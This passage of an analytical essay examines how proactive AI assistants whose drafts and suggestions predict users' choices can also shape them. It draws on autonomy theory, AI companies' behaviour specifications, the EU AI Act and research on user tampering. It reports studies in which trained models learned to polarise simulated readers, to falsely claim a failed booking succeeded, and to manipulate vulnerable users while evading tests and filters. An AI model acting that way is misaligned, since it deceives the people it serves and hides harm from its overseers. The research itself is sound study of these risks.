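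An assistant's memory can lose information that an ordinary log can keep. A log entry can show that Ruth declined an invitation and that the assistant wrote the refusal. If the assistant condenses a winter of such entries into "Ruth prefers quiet evenings", the note no longer shows that the assistant wrote the refusals, so the assistant can't discount the ones it helped to cause. Developers could follow Chaney and colleagues' advice by storing, with each note, how many of the choices behind it came after a suggestion from the assistant.

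Ruth can also tell her assistant what she wants, which most feeds make difficult. If she says she'd like to see more of her old friends this year, the assistant has evidence about her aims that its own drafts didn't produce. It could then put Tom's invitation at the top of her inbox despite her record, or point out that she has turned down five friends in a row. Whether it does either depends on how it weighs what she says against what she has done. Her words and her record will conflict most when she is trying to change a habit, and a system built only to predict her next reply may be more accurate if it relies on the habit.

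## Whether shaping a user's intent violates autonomy

If the draft under Tom's email turned Ruth's acceptance into a refusal, the assistant steered her, but that doesn't mean it wronged her. Her sister could have changed her mind just as easily by mentioning that the restaurant is noisy, and hardly anyone would think that this undermined Ruth's autonomy.

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, define autonomy as self-government, which can be local or global. Roughly, local autonomy concerns particular decisions and global autonomy concerns a whole life. A single draft could reduce Ruth's control over one Friday without much affecting how she runs her life, but a year of drafts might affect both. Philosophers disagree about what self-government requires, and their theories lead to different conclusions about the same draft.

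### Whether she endorses the desire

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt compared two drug addicts who both crave the drug and take it. The unwilling addict wants the craving not to move him, so he acts on a desire he disowns. The willing addict is glad of his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. For Frankfurt, the desire is the willing addict's own because he endorses it with a second-order desire, which is a desire about his desires. Gerald Dworkin's *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) similarly defines autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and then accept them or try to change them.

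Suppose Ruth is tired and part of her wants to stay at home. If she has promised herself to see more of her old friends this year, the draft refusal leads her to act on a desire she disowns. But if she thinks she needs a quiet month, the refusal is her own, even though she would have accepted without the draft.

On this view, it hardly matters that software wrote the refusal. Ruth would have been no more autonomous if she had typed it herself, out of the same tiredness and against the same resolution. The complaint is that the assistant favors whichever desire she usually acts on. Her record shows that she chose staying in over going out most evenings this year, but not which desire she wanted to act on.

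In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou apply Frankfurt's idea to assistants that plan or carry out a person's actions. They ask whether someone can fully own an action that an assistant accurately predicted and then performed, and whether she will take responsibility or blame the machine if it goes badly. In Frankfurt's terms, she can own the action if she endorses the desire behind it.

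That answer is inadequate if the assistant also shaped Ruth's endorsement. In the choice-blindness experiments, people defended choices they had never made and later came to prefer them. After the assistant has spent a winter drafting refusals for her, Ruth might sincerely say that she has always been happiest at home. Frankfurt accepted that such an endorsement still counts, since he held that it doesn't matter how a person came to identify with a desire. In his earlier work, Dworkin added the condition that other people must not have manipulated the person's reflection.

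### How the preference arose

John Christman argued in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) that whether a person is autonomous with respect to a desire depends on how she came to have it. She is not autonomous if she would have resisted the process that produced the desire, had she paid attention to it. Her reflection must also be minimally rational and free from influences that stop her examining herself. In later work, he asked whether she would feel alienated from the desire once she considered how it arose.

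Suppose someone tells Ruth that she has declined 20 invitations since October, and that the assistant drafted 15 of those refusals before she typed anything. Her preference for quiet evenings passes Christman's test if she replies that she needed the rest, but fails if she is dismayed and no longer trusts the preference, even though she endorsed it until then. Developers could try this with users if they had kept a record of which refusals followed a draft.

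The result would be hard to interpret, though. Telling someone that software shaped her tastes may provoke reactance, leading her to reject a preference she would otherwise have kept. Or she may have had the preference for so long that it influences how she judges its history, and she finds nothing to object to.

The test also works for a single email, where the history lasts a few seconds. The trained writer in *Reactive Writers* who typed fast to keep suggestions away was resisting in the way Christman describes. The participant who didn't mind the text drifting because they could take sentences back is a less clear case, since a person may be free to undo a change without accepting how it came about.

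### Hidden influence

A draft might also wrong Ruth because of what somebody did to her, regardless of what she thinks of the result. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum distinguish manipulation from persuasion, which gives a person reasons, and from coercion, which leaves her no acceptable alternative. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. This wrongs her because the manipulator takes over her decision while letting her believe she made it in the ordinary way.

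Ruth can see that the assistant drafted a refusal, but she may not realise that reading it first made her less likely to accept. Even so, an ordinary draft is a poor example of manipulation, because nobody timed it to reach her at a weak moment. If the assistant had learned that she edits less on the train and saved its refusals for her journey home, it would be exploiting her haste, since defaults seem to have the most influence on people in a hurry.

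It is harder to say whether anyone intended that. The developers may have asked only for a higher acceptance rate, and the software may have found the train by itself. If they noticed the pattern and kept it because the acceptance rate was good, they could hardly call it an accident. If they never noticed, Susser and colleagues' definition doesn't seem to apply, although Ruth misses the dinner either way. Their account is about what one person does to another, so it is hard to apply to a self-fulfilling forecast that nobody planned.

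Disclosure has a related problem. Telling users that "drafts like this make people more likely to decline" would make the influence less hidden. But in experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, warning people did not stop slanted suggestions from changing their opinions. A developer could therefore add a label to avoid the charge of manipulation and still influence users just as much.

### Getting there first

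Ruth might endorse her refusal, accept how it arose and know exactly how the draft influenced her, yet still have lost something, because she never got as far as asking herself whether to go. Schiller and colleagues argue that an assistant that anticipates what people will do also preempts their initiative.

Philosophers often distinguish predicting what one will do from deciding it. *Decision and Prediction* (Hieronymi, 2026) contrasts predicting that you will lose a match with deciding to throw it. The prediction rests on ordinary evidence, such as your opponent's record, while the decision rests on what you take to be reasons for losing, such as a bribe. Ruth's past refusals are good evidence that she will decline, but not much of a reason to decline. The draft presents her with a prediction of whether she will go at the point where she has to decide whether to go.

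Hieronymi, however, challenges the common idea that the two questions belong to different standpoints, and everyday cases give some reason to doubt it. If Ruth knows that a day of meetings always exhausts her, expecting to be exhausted is a good reason to stay in. The draft causes trouble when it gives her the conclusion without the evidence, because she can't tell whether the assistant predicted her exhaustion or just counted her past refusals.

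In *If AI Is Predicting Your Future, Are You Still Free?*, a Wired essay that NAB Amplify quotes, the philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that respecting people includes acknowledging that they can change. If we treat someone according to a forecast, we deny her the chance to "defy the odds". This objection is strongest when an assistant acts on its own. Ruth can delete a draft that declines a dinner invitation, but if the assistant declines for her, she may never learn that she would have gone to this one.

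Schiller and colleagues worry that personal assistants will keep serving people's existing preferences, making it harder for people to discover that they want something different. They quote a standard from *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Iason Gabriel and colleagues, under which an assistant meets a user's expectations by choosing actions that won't surprise her. This sensibly guards against an assistant booking a flight the user didn't want. But it doesn't protect Ruth from a habit she would like to break, because a twentieth refusal would surprise her less than anything else the assistant could write.

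Accurate predictions do not guarantee that a system respects users' autonomy. *Prediction Accuracy and Autonomy* (Angwald, Areskoug and Said, 2022) reviews research on recommender systems, asks how far the field's objectives fit users' own goals, and proposes changes to YouTube's recommendations. *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (2021) found that participants named recommendations far more often than any other feature of the YouTube app as undermining their sense of agency. It traces the problem to systems that learn from what users do and largely neglect what they say they want, which reinforces the habits of the current self instead of helping people become their "aspirational self".

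A sense of agency differs from autonomy. People who used slanted writing assistants mostly felt in control, while someone who resents YouTube's recommendations may still choose videos independently of them. The study's explanation is more useful here than its count of complaints because it applies even to a prediction that doesn't influence anyone. An assistant could perfectly predict what Ruth would refuse without prompting and still help her live in a way she is trying to leave behind.

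### Where the verdicts differ

Five versions of the invitation separate the theories.

| What happened | Does Ruth endorse the desire? (Frankfurt, Dworkin) | Does she accept how it arose? (Christman) | Did someone exploit a weakness covertly? (Susser and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| She had no view, sent the draft, and doesn't mind learning that it tipped her | Yes | Yes | No |
| She had resolved to see old friends, sent the draft because a long week had tired her, and regrets it | **No** | Yes | No |
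| She now prefers quiet evenings, but is dismayed to learn how many refusals the assistant wrote | Yes | **No** | No |
| She is happy with her refusal and its history, but the developers timed the draft to catch her in a hurry | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| The assistant sent the refusal she would have written, without asking her | Yes | Yes | No |

The answers in bold count against the assistant or its makers. The last row has none, although many people would find that case the most intrusive. The three theories concern Ruth's desires and how she came to decide, but here the assistant didn't change her desires and acted without letting her decide. She lost the authority to answer her own mail. The argument about initiative explains this better than the other three.

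Taken literally, though, that argument implies that the assistant acts wrongly in every row, including the one in which Ruth has no complaint. It also implies that a waiter acts wrongly by bringing a regular customer's coffee before she orders. A narrower and more plausible version is that an assistant may anticipate someone's answer but needs her permission to answer for her. If Ruth had told the assistant to decline anything that clashed with a meeting, it could do so without pre-empting her, because she would already have made that decision.

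### If there was no intent to override

Talk of overriding Ruth's choice assumes that she had made one. Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often work out a preference only when somebody asks for it, and that how they are asked affects the answer. In experiments that he and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971, one bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. Another offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The average payoffs were almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversal among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

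If those people had a settled preference between the bets, one of their answers didn't match it. Slovic argues that people weigh the features differently when they choose than when they set a price. Someone naming a price in dollars tends to start from the $16 and adjust downwards, but not far enough. Ruth could be in a similar position, with no settled preference for a question to uncover. She might say yes if someone asked whether she'd like to see Tom, and no if they asked whether she wanted to go out after a day of meetings.

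This is a good reply to the claim that the draft overrode her, at least on the train. It doesn't help much against Christman, whose theory is about how preferences form and so fits constructed ones particularly well. If the way of asking partly determines the answer, whoever designs the draft shares responsibility for the result. Ruth also has more to draw on than someone pricing an unfamiliar bet, including her history with Tom, a resolution about old friends and perhaps a promise to her sister. An answer she builds from those is more her own than one built from whatever sentence is already in front of her.

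### If every interface influences

Thaler and Sunstein point out that choice architecture is unavoidable, because options have to appear in some order and something has to happen if people do nothing. Even a blank reply box encourages people to write short answers and to put the email off until Tom has given the table to someone else. If influence alone violated autonomy, every email program would violate it.

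Designers can't be expected to avoid all influence, but that doesn't justify any particular influence. People can't avoid affecting one another either, and we still distinguish between advising a friend and deceiving her. Designers can also compare whether each option favours one answer. A blank box may lead Ruth to answer late or briefly, but neither it nor a pair of equal buttons favours refusing over accepting. A drafted refusal favours one answer to the question she is deciding, and it does so because of who she is. Even a weak influence of that kind needs a justification, such as the time it saves her, and the developer should have to show that a more even-handed design couldn't save her nearly as much.

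### If she would rather not choose

Ruth would be glad to give up many decisions. In *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015), Sunstein argues that people often have good reason to let someone else decide, and that forcing them to choose can itself be paternalistic. Suppose 55 of the 60 emails Ruth answers each day confirm a time or acknowledge a document. An assistant that handled those would leave her more attention for the other five. She would lose some local autonomy over routine replies but probably gain global autonomy.

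This seems to me the best argument for proactive assistants, and the theories of autonomy don't defeat it. A willing delegator endorses the arrangement, as Frankfurt requires, and would accept how it came about, as Christman requires. But the argument supports only the delegation Ruth chose, and she didn't ask the assistant which friends to keep when she gave it access to her calendar to confirm meetings.

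Software may also have trouble telling large choices from small ones. In a log of emails, a two-line note declining dinner looks much like one confirming a dentist's appointment. Some small choices add up to a large one. Ruth might reasonably let the assistant answer any one invitation, yet want to decide for herself whether she is someone who sees her friends. One remedy is for her to set the categories and for the assistant to show her now and then what it has done in each, so that she has a chance to notice if it has turned down five friends in a row.

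### If a good friend does the same

People who know us well finish our sentences, order for us and tell us we'll hate a film, and we mostly take this as affection. If Ruth's sister is allowed to guess that Ruth won't want to go on Friday, it seems odd to forbid an assistant from making the same guess.

Schiller and colleagues consider a version of this reply about human personal assistants. They answer that a human assistant has a position and a life of her own, whereas an AI assistant exists only in relation to its user. It's not obvious why this difference should affect whether Ruth's decision is her own. Having a separate life can even make someone a worse adviser, since Ruth's sister, for example, may want a babysitter on Friday. An AI assistant without such interests might be more impartial.

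The difference is probably in what friends do with their predictions. Ruth's sister might predict that Ruth will refuse and say, "You've been in all winter, and you like Tom." She can argue against the refusal because she also knows what Ruth hopes for. She gives reasons that Ruth can dispute, and she isn't present at every email. An assistant could behave this way too, for example by writing "You have a full day on Friday, but you said you wanted to see more of your old friends" and leaving the reply blank. So the comparison with a friend defends anticipating what Ruth wants, but it gives less support to a draft that appears without a reason and before Ruth has spoken.

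### Which self to serve

Asking the assistant to serve what Ruth really wants assumes that what she wants doesn't change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. If the assistant obeys, it breaks the instruction she gave for this very situation.

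In a second version, the assistant contributed to the change. Its developers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly, free of guilt and truly satisfied. She now endorses what the assistant did, though she would have been horrified by it before she changed.

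Frankfurt's theory favours the later Alice, who has the desire and approves of it. Christman's would at least require her to consider how she came to have it. But siding with the earlier self whenever the two disagree doesn't work either. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant could motivate him to pursue it, but once he was a poet he would be averse to that life. They also describe Charlie, who starts using a therapy chatbot while he still approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that followed the preferences he had when he signed up would encourage those patterns, even if he was going to question them later.

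Carroll and colleagues use a formal model of changing preferences to compare eight ways of deciding which preferences an assistant should serve. Each one either leads the assistant to influence people in undesirable ways or makes it so cautious that it does nothing in many situations. They add that changing the story in an example, while keeping its mathematical structure, can make an objectionable influence seem welcome. Whether we approve of the change in Alice therefore depends partly on our views about fast food and health, even though a theory of autonomy was supposed to let us set those views aside.

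Ruth faces a milder version. In January she asks the assistant to help her see more of her friends, but by June she would rather stay at home. If the assistant keeps acting on her January request, it will pester her, but if it follows her current preference, it may be serving one that its own drafts helped to create. Knowing whether she would have changed anyway would help, but it wouldn't settle the matter, because people can give up a resolution for good reasons, and sometimes those reasons come from an assistant.

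A reasonable compromise is for the assistant to remind her of the January resolution once and then do what she decides in June. Alice's case is harder because she explicitly asked for her earlier wishes to be able to override her later ones. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved the general problem.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

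OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents on how they want their models to behave, and both address some of these questions. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of its five organising values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The revision also explains how models should use conversations and memories to understand what people intend and prefer.

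*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage closest to Ruth's case. OpenAI wants its models to go beyond literal instructions and consider how a user might respond if shown overlooked consequences or given a chance to think. For example, a model can point out that someone might later regret sending an angry email. But OpenAI writes that a model risks paternalism if it privately decides what someone "really" wants, and that a forecast of where the user's thinking will end up is not "a decision the user has already made".

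OpenAI's passage is about what a user would decide on reflection. If a model may not treat that as settled and act on it, it is even less justified in acting on a guess based on habit. An assistant would seem to violate the passage if it sent Ruth's refusal without her permission, but not if it only drafted the refusal, because the decision would still be hers. The passage therefore offers little protection against a draft that changes her mind.

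OpenAI's other commitments leave a similar gap. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, an earlier OpenAI announcement, said that models should avoid "steering users with an agenda". Steering in the sense used here needs no agenda, and a self-fulfilling forecast usually involves none. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) rules out using the company's models for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. OpenAI treats these principles as red lines, and Mowshowitz reports that they are unchanged. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also rejects optimising models for revenue or time on site, but a team that tuned drafts to raise the acceptance rate would be optimising for neither.

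The revision is arguably looser on unrequested action. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI moved the rule about controlling and communicating side effects from the root level, which users can't override, to the user level, which they can. He regrets the change, although he reports that Claude Opus thought it made no practical difference. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new document.

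Anthropic's approach is closer to the philosophers' accounts of manipulation. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions that are theirs to make and to protect their ability to reason for themselves. Claude should influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses or biases. Claude may be manipulating someone if it wouldn't be comfortable telling them how it is influencing them, or if it expects them to be upset when they find out. The sign about disclosure resembles Susser and colleagues' concern with hidden influence, and the one about being upset resembles Christman's test. Anthropic also holds what Claude does without instructions to a higher standard than what it does on request.

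A Claude model that drafted Ruth's refusal could probably pass that check, since it would have nothing to hide and no reason to expect her to be upset. The check depends on the model recognising that it is influencing someone, but when a forecast is self-fulfilling, that influence looks like accuracy. Anthropic calls the constitution the final authority on its vision for Claude, but acknowledges in the website version of *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behaviour might not always live up to it. The constitution can govern what the model writes, but product designers decide whether a draft appears before Ruth has typed anything and which key sends it.

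### The European ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if three further conditions are met. The technique must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The second condition relies on something like the unprompted choice, so the ban doesn't cover a forecast that merely saves Ruth from typing her own refusal. A draft that changes her answer meets that condition, but it is visible, it probably deceives nobody, and a missed dinner is hardly significant harm. Most self-fulfilling forecasts will fall outside the ban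 for the same reasons, although an assistant that used deception to push someone into a ruinous loan could fall within it. *Beyond possessive agency* (Mbioh, 2025) criticises the Act and related British and European laws more broadly, for treating agency as something individuals possess. If people form their preferences partly through the systems they use, a law concerned with single distorted decisions may miss a gradual change in what someone wants.

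## When training rewards an assistant for making users predictable

If an assistant has learned only to imitate Ruth's past replies, any influence its drafts have on her is a side effect. But training can also favour a draft *because* it changes people's answers, and then that influence is likely to grow as the training improves.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, propose a test for what they call *user tampering*. It compares two versions of the same recommender, one trained in the real world and one trained in a world where recommendations can't change anyone's preferences. If the two would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the first exploits user tampering. Nobody can run the second training on real people, and the test would also catch a system that had merely kept up with tastes it changed by accident.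 Still, the test makes clear that showing tampering requires showing that the system's influence on users affected what it learned.

### From a fixed log to live feedback

Suppose developers train Ruth's assistant on her emails from last year, in which she declined a dinner on 3 March. The model scores better if it predicts a refusal, but its prediction can't change what she did. A persuasive refusal and a clumsy one get the same score because they make the same prediction, so training doesn't reward persuasiveness. For the same reason, LongNAP's reward, which was applied to recordings from 2021, couldn't encourage the model to influence users.

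Retraining every month on new replies does not reward a draft for changing what someone writes, because each round fits replies that people have already sent. Steering can still build up as a side effect, since earlier drafts caused some of those replies.

Suppose the developers score each draft by whether Ruth sends it, and use reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The persuasive refusal scores higher than the clumsy one because more of the people who would have accepted end up sending it. An answer that most people didn't originally want can therefore become the best-scoring forecast, even if each score depends on only a single email. Part of the gain may be harmless, since a well-written refusal also saves time for people who were going to refuse, but the share of drafts sent doesn't distinguish these people from those who were persuaded.

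Training over many turns also rewards the assistant for changing what Ruth will want later. Suppose the assistant earns a point for each draft she sends. At first she would send 60% of acceptance drafts and 40% of refusal drafts, but three refusal drafts in a row would give her a taste for staying in, and she would then send 90% of refusal drafts.

| Invitations counted in the reward | Points from drafting only acceptances | Points from drafting only refusals |
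|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.5 |

Over ten invitations, the software gets a higher total reward by doing badly at first and making Ruth more predictable. It can learn this without any concept of her tastes, as long as it tries this pattern and the alternative often enough, with her or with people like her, and receives the total reward for each.

Training on a fixed log isn't complete protection either. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways a model could come to choose forecasts for their influence even though nobody trained it to. One is generalisation. A model trained only on historical data might end up choosing whichever forecast it expects to score best, and keep doing so after deployment, when its forecasts affect the outcome. Hudson doesn't claim to have observed this. Another route, selection among competing models, has been simulated.

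### Selecting the versions that score best

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that developers can introduce long-term steering without training any model to look ahead. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is their term for a change an algorithm causes in its own inputs. An incentive to cause such a change is *present* if the change would raise the algorithm's score. It is *hidden* if the algorithm behaves as though the incentive weren't there, usually because the training method gives it no way to learn that the change affects its score. A different training method can reveal the incentive even if the algorithm is scored in the same way.

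Researchers built a very simple test in which a model has to predict two random numbers that each average zero, so zero is the best guess for both. But if the model guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes trivial to predict. Ordinary training, which only reduces the current error, kept the guesses near zero. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a model in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The surviving models often guessed above 0.5, accepting a larger error now for a smaller one later. This happened more with large populations and frequent replacement.

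No individual model had planned anything. Some copies happened to guess high, their next predictions were easier, and the selection step copied them.

Krueger and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated news recommender, in which seeing an article made users more interested in its topic and good recommendations made them more likely to come back. Every ten steps, the more accurate of 20 recommenders replaced the less accurate ones. With this selection, accuracy rose sooner and users' interests drifted faster and further than without it. Among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, those trained with selection had caused more drift than equally accurate ones trained without it. The researchers had built the drift into the simulation, so they found only that selection increased it.

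A company does something similar if it runs several versions of an assistant for a month, keeps the one with the highest acceptance rate and builds the next versions from it. The company would run far fewer rounds than the simulation did, so the effect might be slight.

### A recommender that learned to polarise

Kasirzadeh and Evans used reinforcement learning to train a recommender on simulated readers of political news, and it learned a more elaborate strategy. The recommender made 30 recommendations to each reader, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a point per click. A moderately left-wing reader started with a 30% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one. Each article from the opposing side made partisan readers more likely to click on their own side's articles later.

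With left-wing readers, the trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. For the rest of the session it showed them left-wing articles, which drew extra clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing readers. It couldn't polarise centrists, and it mostly showed them what they already preferred. It also used this strategy on kinds of reader that were not in its training.

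Kasirzadeh and Evans found that the polarising strategy performed only about as well as a crude alternative, which recommended at random for ten articles and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Developers could have avoided the tampering with little loss of performance, yet training produced it every time the researchers repeated the process.

The researchers built the polarising effect into the simulation, and the experiments on real feeds mostly found little or no effect on political attitudes. But the simulation does show that reinforcement learning will find and use such an effect if it exists, even for a small gain.

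### Whose preferences the reward uses

If an assistant can change what Ruth wants, developers have to decide which of her preferences should count when they score it. Carroll and colleagues address this problem with the formal model behind their stories of Alice and Derek. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function that scores each step. Their *dynamic-reward* version adds the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs and moods. They write this state as θ, which stood for the model in the theory of performative prediction. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same step can earn different scores, and the assistant's actions can move the person from one θ to another.

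In the paper's main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but he would if he became a conspiracy theorist. Showing him the first one scores −100 by his preferences at the time. It also converts him, so each later one scores +100. If training adds up the scores as they occur, converting Bob is worthwhile if the interaction lasts at least three steps.

Common ways of training correspond roughly to different choices of θ.

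| Preferences used to score each step | Training that resembles this | What it can reward |
|---|---|---|
| Those the person has at that moment | Recommenders trained on clicks over a long period | Making the person easier to please |
| Those the person ends up with | Chatbots trained on ratings of finished answers | Winning the person over before the rating |
| Those the person started with | Chatbots trained over long conversations against a fixed model of what people like | Keeping the person as they were |
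| Current ones, counting only the next step | Recommenders that look one click ahead | Clickbait |

Carroll and colleagues show that the third choice can lead to *lock-in*, even though an assistant seems to have nothing to gain from changing preferences that will never be used to score it. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when developers measure what he likes, and he later loses interest by chance. The assistant scores best by converting him back. Measuring his preferences again every few months may not help, because he will give the same answers as long as he is locked in.

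They also prove that if an assistant can cause one irreversible change in someone's preferences, and the average reward after the change would be higher than anything it could earn without it, then over a long enough period the best policy is always to cause the change. In the invitation example, Ruth sends 90% of drafts after the change and at most 60% before it, so drafting refusals eventually earns more reward. The theorem doesn't establish how many real users can be changed in this way, or how easily.

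### Training on users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, moved from toy worlds to real language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. The users were still simulated, with other language models playing them. In each round, the model talked to these users, received a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and was trained on those ratings. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

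In one scenario, the model tried to book a trip for the user and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings when they heard about it. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to cast doubt on whether the trip was a good idea.

Another scenario is closer to Ruth's case, because the user hadn't decided what to do. The user asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, then either tried it or didn't, and then rated the rest of the conversation. In the simulation, people who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic. But the reward depends on what an undecided person does after hearing from the model, which is the structure that worries critics of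 proactive assistants.

In conversations resembling therapy, they then made only 2% of users willing to reward the model for encouraging a harmful habit. Those users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them and give everyone else appropriate advice, even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility. A developer who looked at average behaviour would see very little wrong. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly failed to distinguish the harmful models from the original, and they showed no difference when 2% of users were vulnerable.

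Two attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data, in some runs up to 75% of it, barely reduced the harm but improved scores on the standard tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, it stopped the lying, but the model instead learned to talk users out of the trip with nudges that were harder for the filter to detect than lies, such as asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

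The same kinds of behaviour emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so they weren't specific to one model. All these models are small and old by current standards, and the training optimised only one or two turns ahead. When Williams and colleagues tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and the harm didn't increase much. They had no real users, partly for ethical reasons, but they cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the real people checking their answers. It seems fairly well established that rewarding a model with users' reactions can teach it to steer users who are open to being steered. Studies with simulated users can't establish how many real users are open to it, or in which decisions.

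### Why some query suggestions no longer chase clicks

Systems that suggest a user's next question face this problem because clicks on suggestions are easy to count. *Quality Over Clicks* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes several recent systems that use a model of the click-through rate to decide which suggestions to reward, including one that relied on more than 20 million records of past interactions. This training gives more reward to suggestions that people click on, whether or not they were about to ask those questions.

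Sun and colleagues, at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, instead trained a shopping assistant's suggestions on ratings from a larger language model. The larger model rates each suggestion on whether the assistant could answer it, whether it is factually plausible, and whether it moves the conversation forward. They multiply the three ratings, so a suggestion that scores zero on any of them gets no reward. The researchers used these ratings mainly because a new assistant has too few clicks to train a model that predicts them reliably. They also argue that a suggestion can attract clicks while being misleading or impossible to answer.

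None of the three ratings measures whether the shopper would have asked the question unprompted. The third is higher when a suggestion adds something new, such as a brand or a budget. Someone who asks for running shoes with no budget in mind may see "running shoes under $50" and adopt that budget. This can be helpful, but it means that dropping clicks from the reward reduces the incentive to be persuasive without making the suggestions neutral.

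The model first learned from suggestions that people had clicked on, and the company judged the finished system by how much people used the chat and how much they bought. Chat activity rose by 6.8% over an earlier version, orders by 8.5% and the value of sales by 12.8%. If the company keeps choosing versions by those figures, it will be selecting for influence on users, much as Krueger and colleagues simulated, even though no single version is rewarded for influencing them.

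### Hiding the forecast or looking less far ahead

Researchers have proposed several ways to remove the reward for influence. Their papers include proofs and simulations, but no tests on deployed assistants.

The simplest idea is to have the assistant make some forecasts without showing them or acting on them, and to train it only on what users do on those occasions. If Ruth never sees the draft, its wording can't affect her answer, and the assistant scores well only by predicting her unprompted choice. But users get less help, and the method produces little data. Hiding the drafts for one in ten of Ruth's thirty dinner invitations a year would produce three examples, so developers would have to combine data from many users.

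Earlier drafts can also influence what a user does on a hidden occasion. In the invitation example, three refusal drafts make Ruth prefer staying in, so she then refuses most invitations whether or not she sees a draft. An assistant trained to maximize its total score on hidden occasions over a year would still gain by steering her on the occasions when she does see a draft. The remedy therefore works best for a model that fits one reply at a time, and developers would have to avoid using live acceptance rates to choose between versions.

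A related proposal rewards a system according to what would have happened if it hadn't acted. Kasirzadeh and Evans doubt that existing versions can be applied to recommenders. Those versions assume that a person's hidden preferences don't affect what the system observes next, but a recommender learns from clicks because they reflect preferences. Another version replaces the user's real reactions with those of a frozen model of the user. The system then gains nothing by changing her, but the model goes out of date. If she became interested in politics on her own, the system would keep treating her as someone with no interest in it.

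Shortening the period over which training adds up rewards is easier. In the invitation example, the assistant favors acceptance drafts if it counts fewer than five invitations. But a short horizon still rewards immediate persuasion and can hide later harms. Carroll and colleagues say YouTube explored longer horizons partly because clickbait wins the next click but loses the user's trust.

Short-sightedness is also hard to guarantee. In another of their tests, Krueger and colleagues gave an agent an option that lost it half a point immediately and earned it a full point in the next round. They set the agent to maximize only its reward in the current round, so it should always have declined. In three of five runs, it took the option 80–90% of the time. The agent tended to repeat its choices, so when it took the option, it was often also receiving the point from having taken it in the previous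 round, and it wrongly credited that point to its current choice.

Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any benefit from one learner's influence goes to another. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. When other researchers repeated that simulation, swapping at first reduced the drift by slowing the learning. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and users' interests drifted further.

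### Leaving changed preferences out of the score

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a more selective approach. Developers mark part of the world as *delicate* if it is hard to specify what it should be like and easy to cause harm by manipulating it. A user's preferences are an obvious candidate. Training then scores each action in a simulation where the delicate part develops as it would have under some harmless default, so the score excludes any benefit that comes from changing that part.

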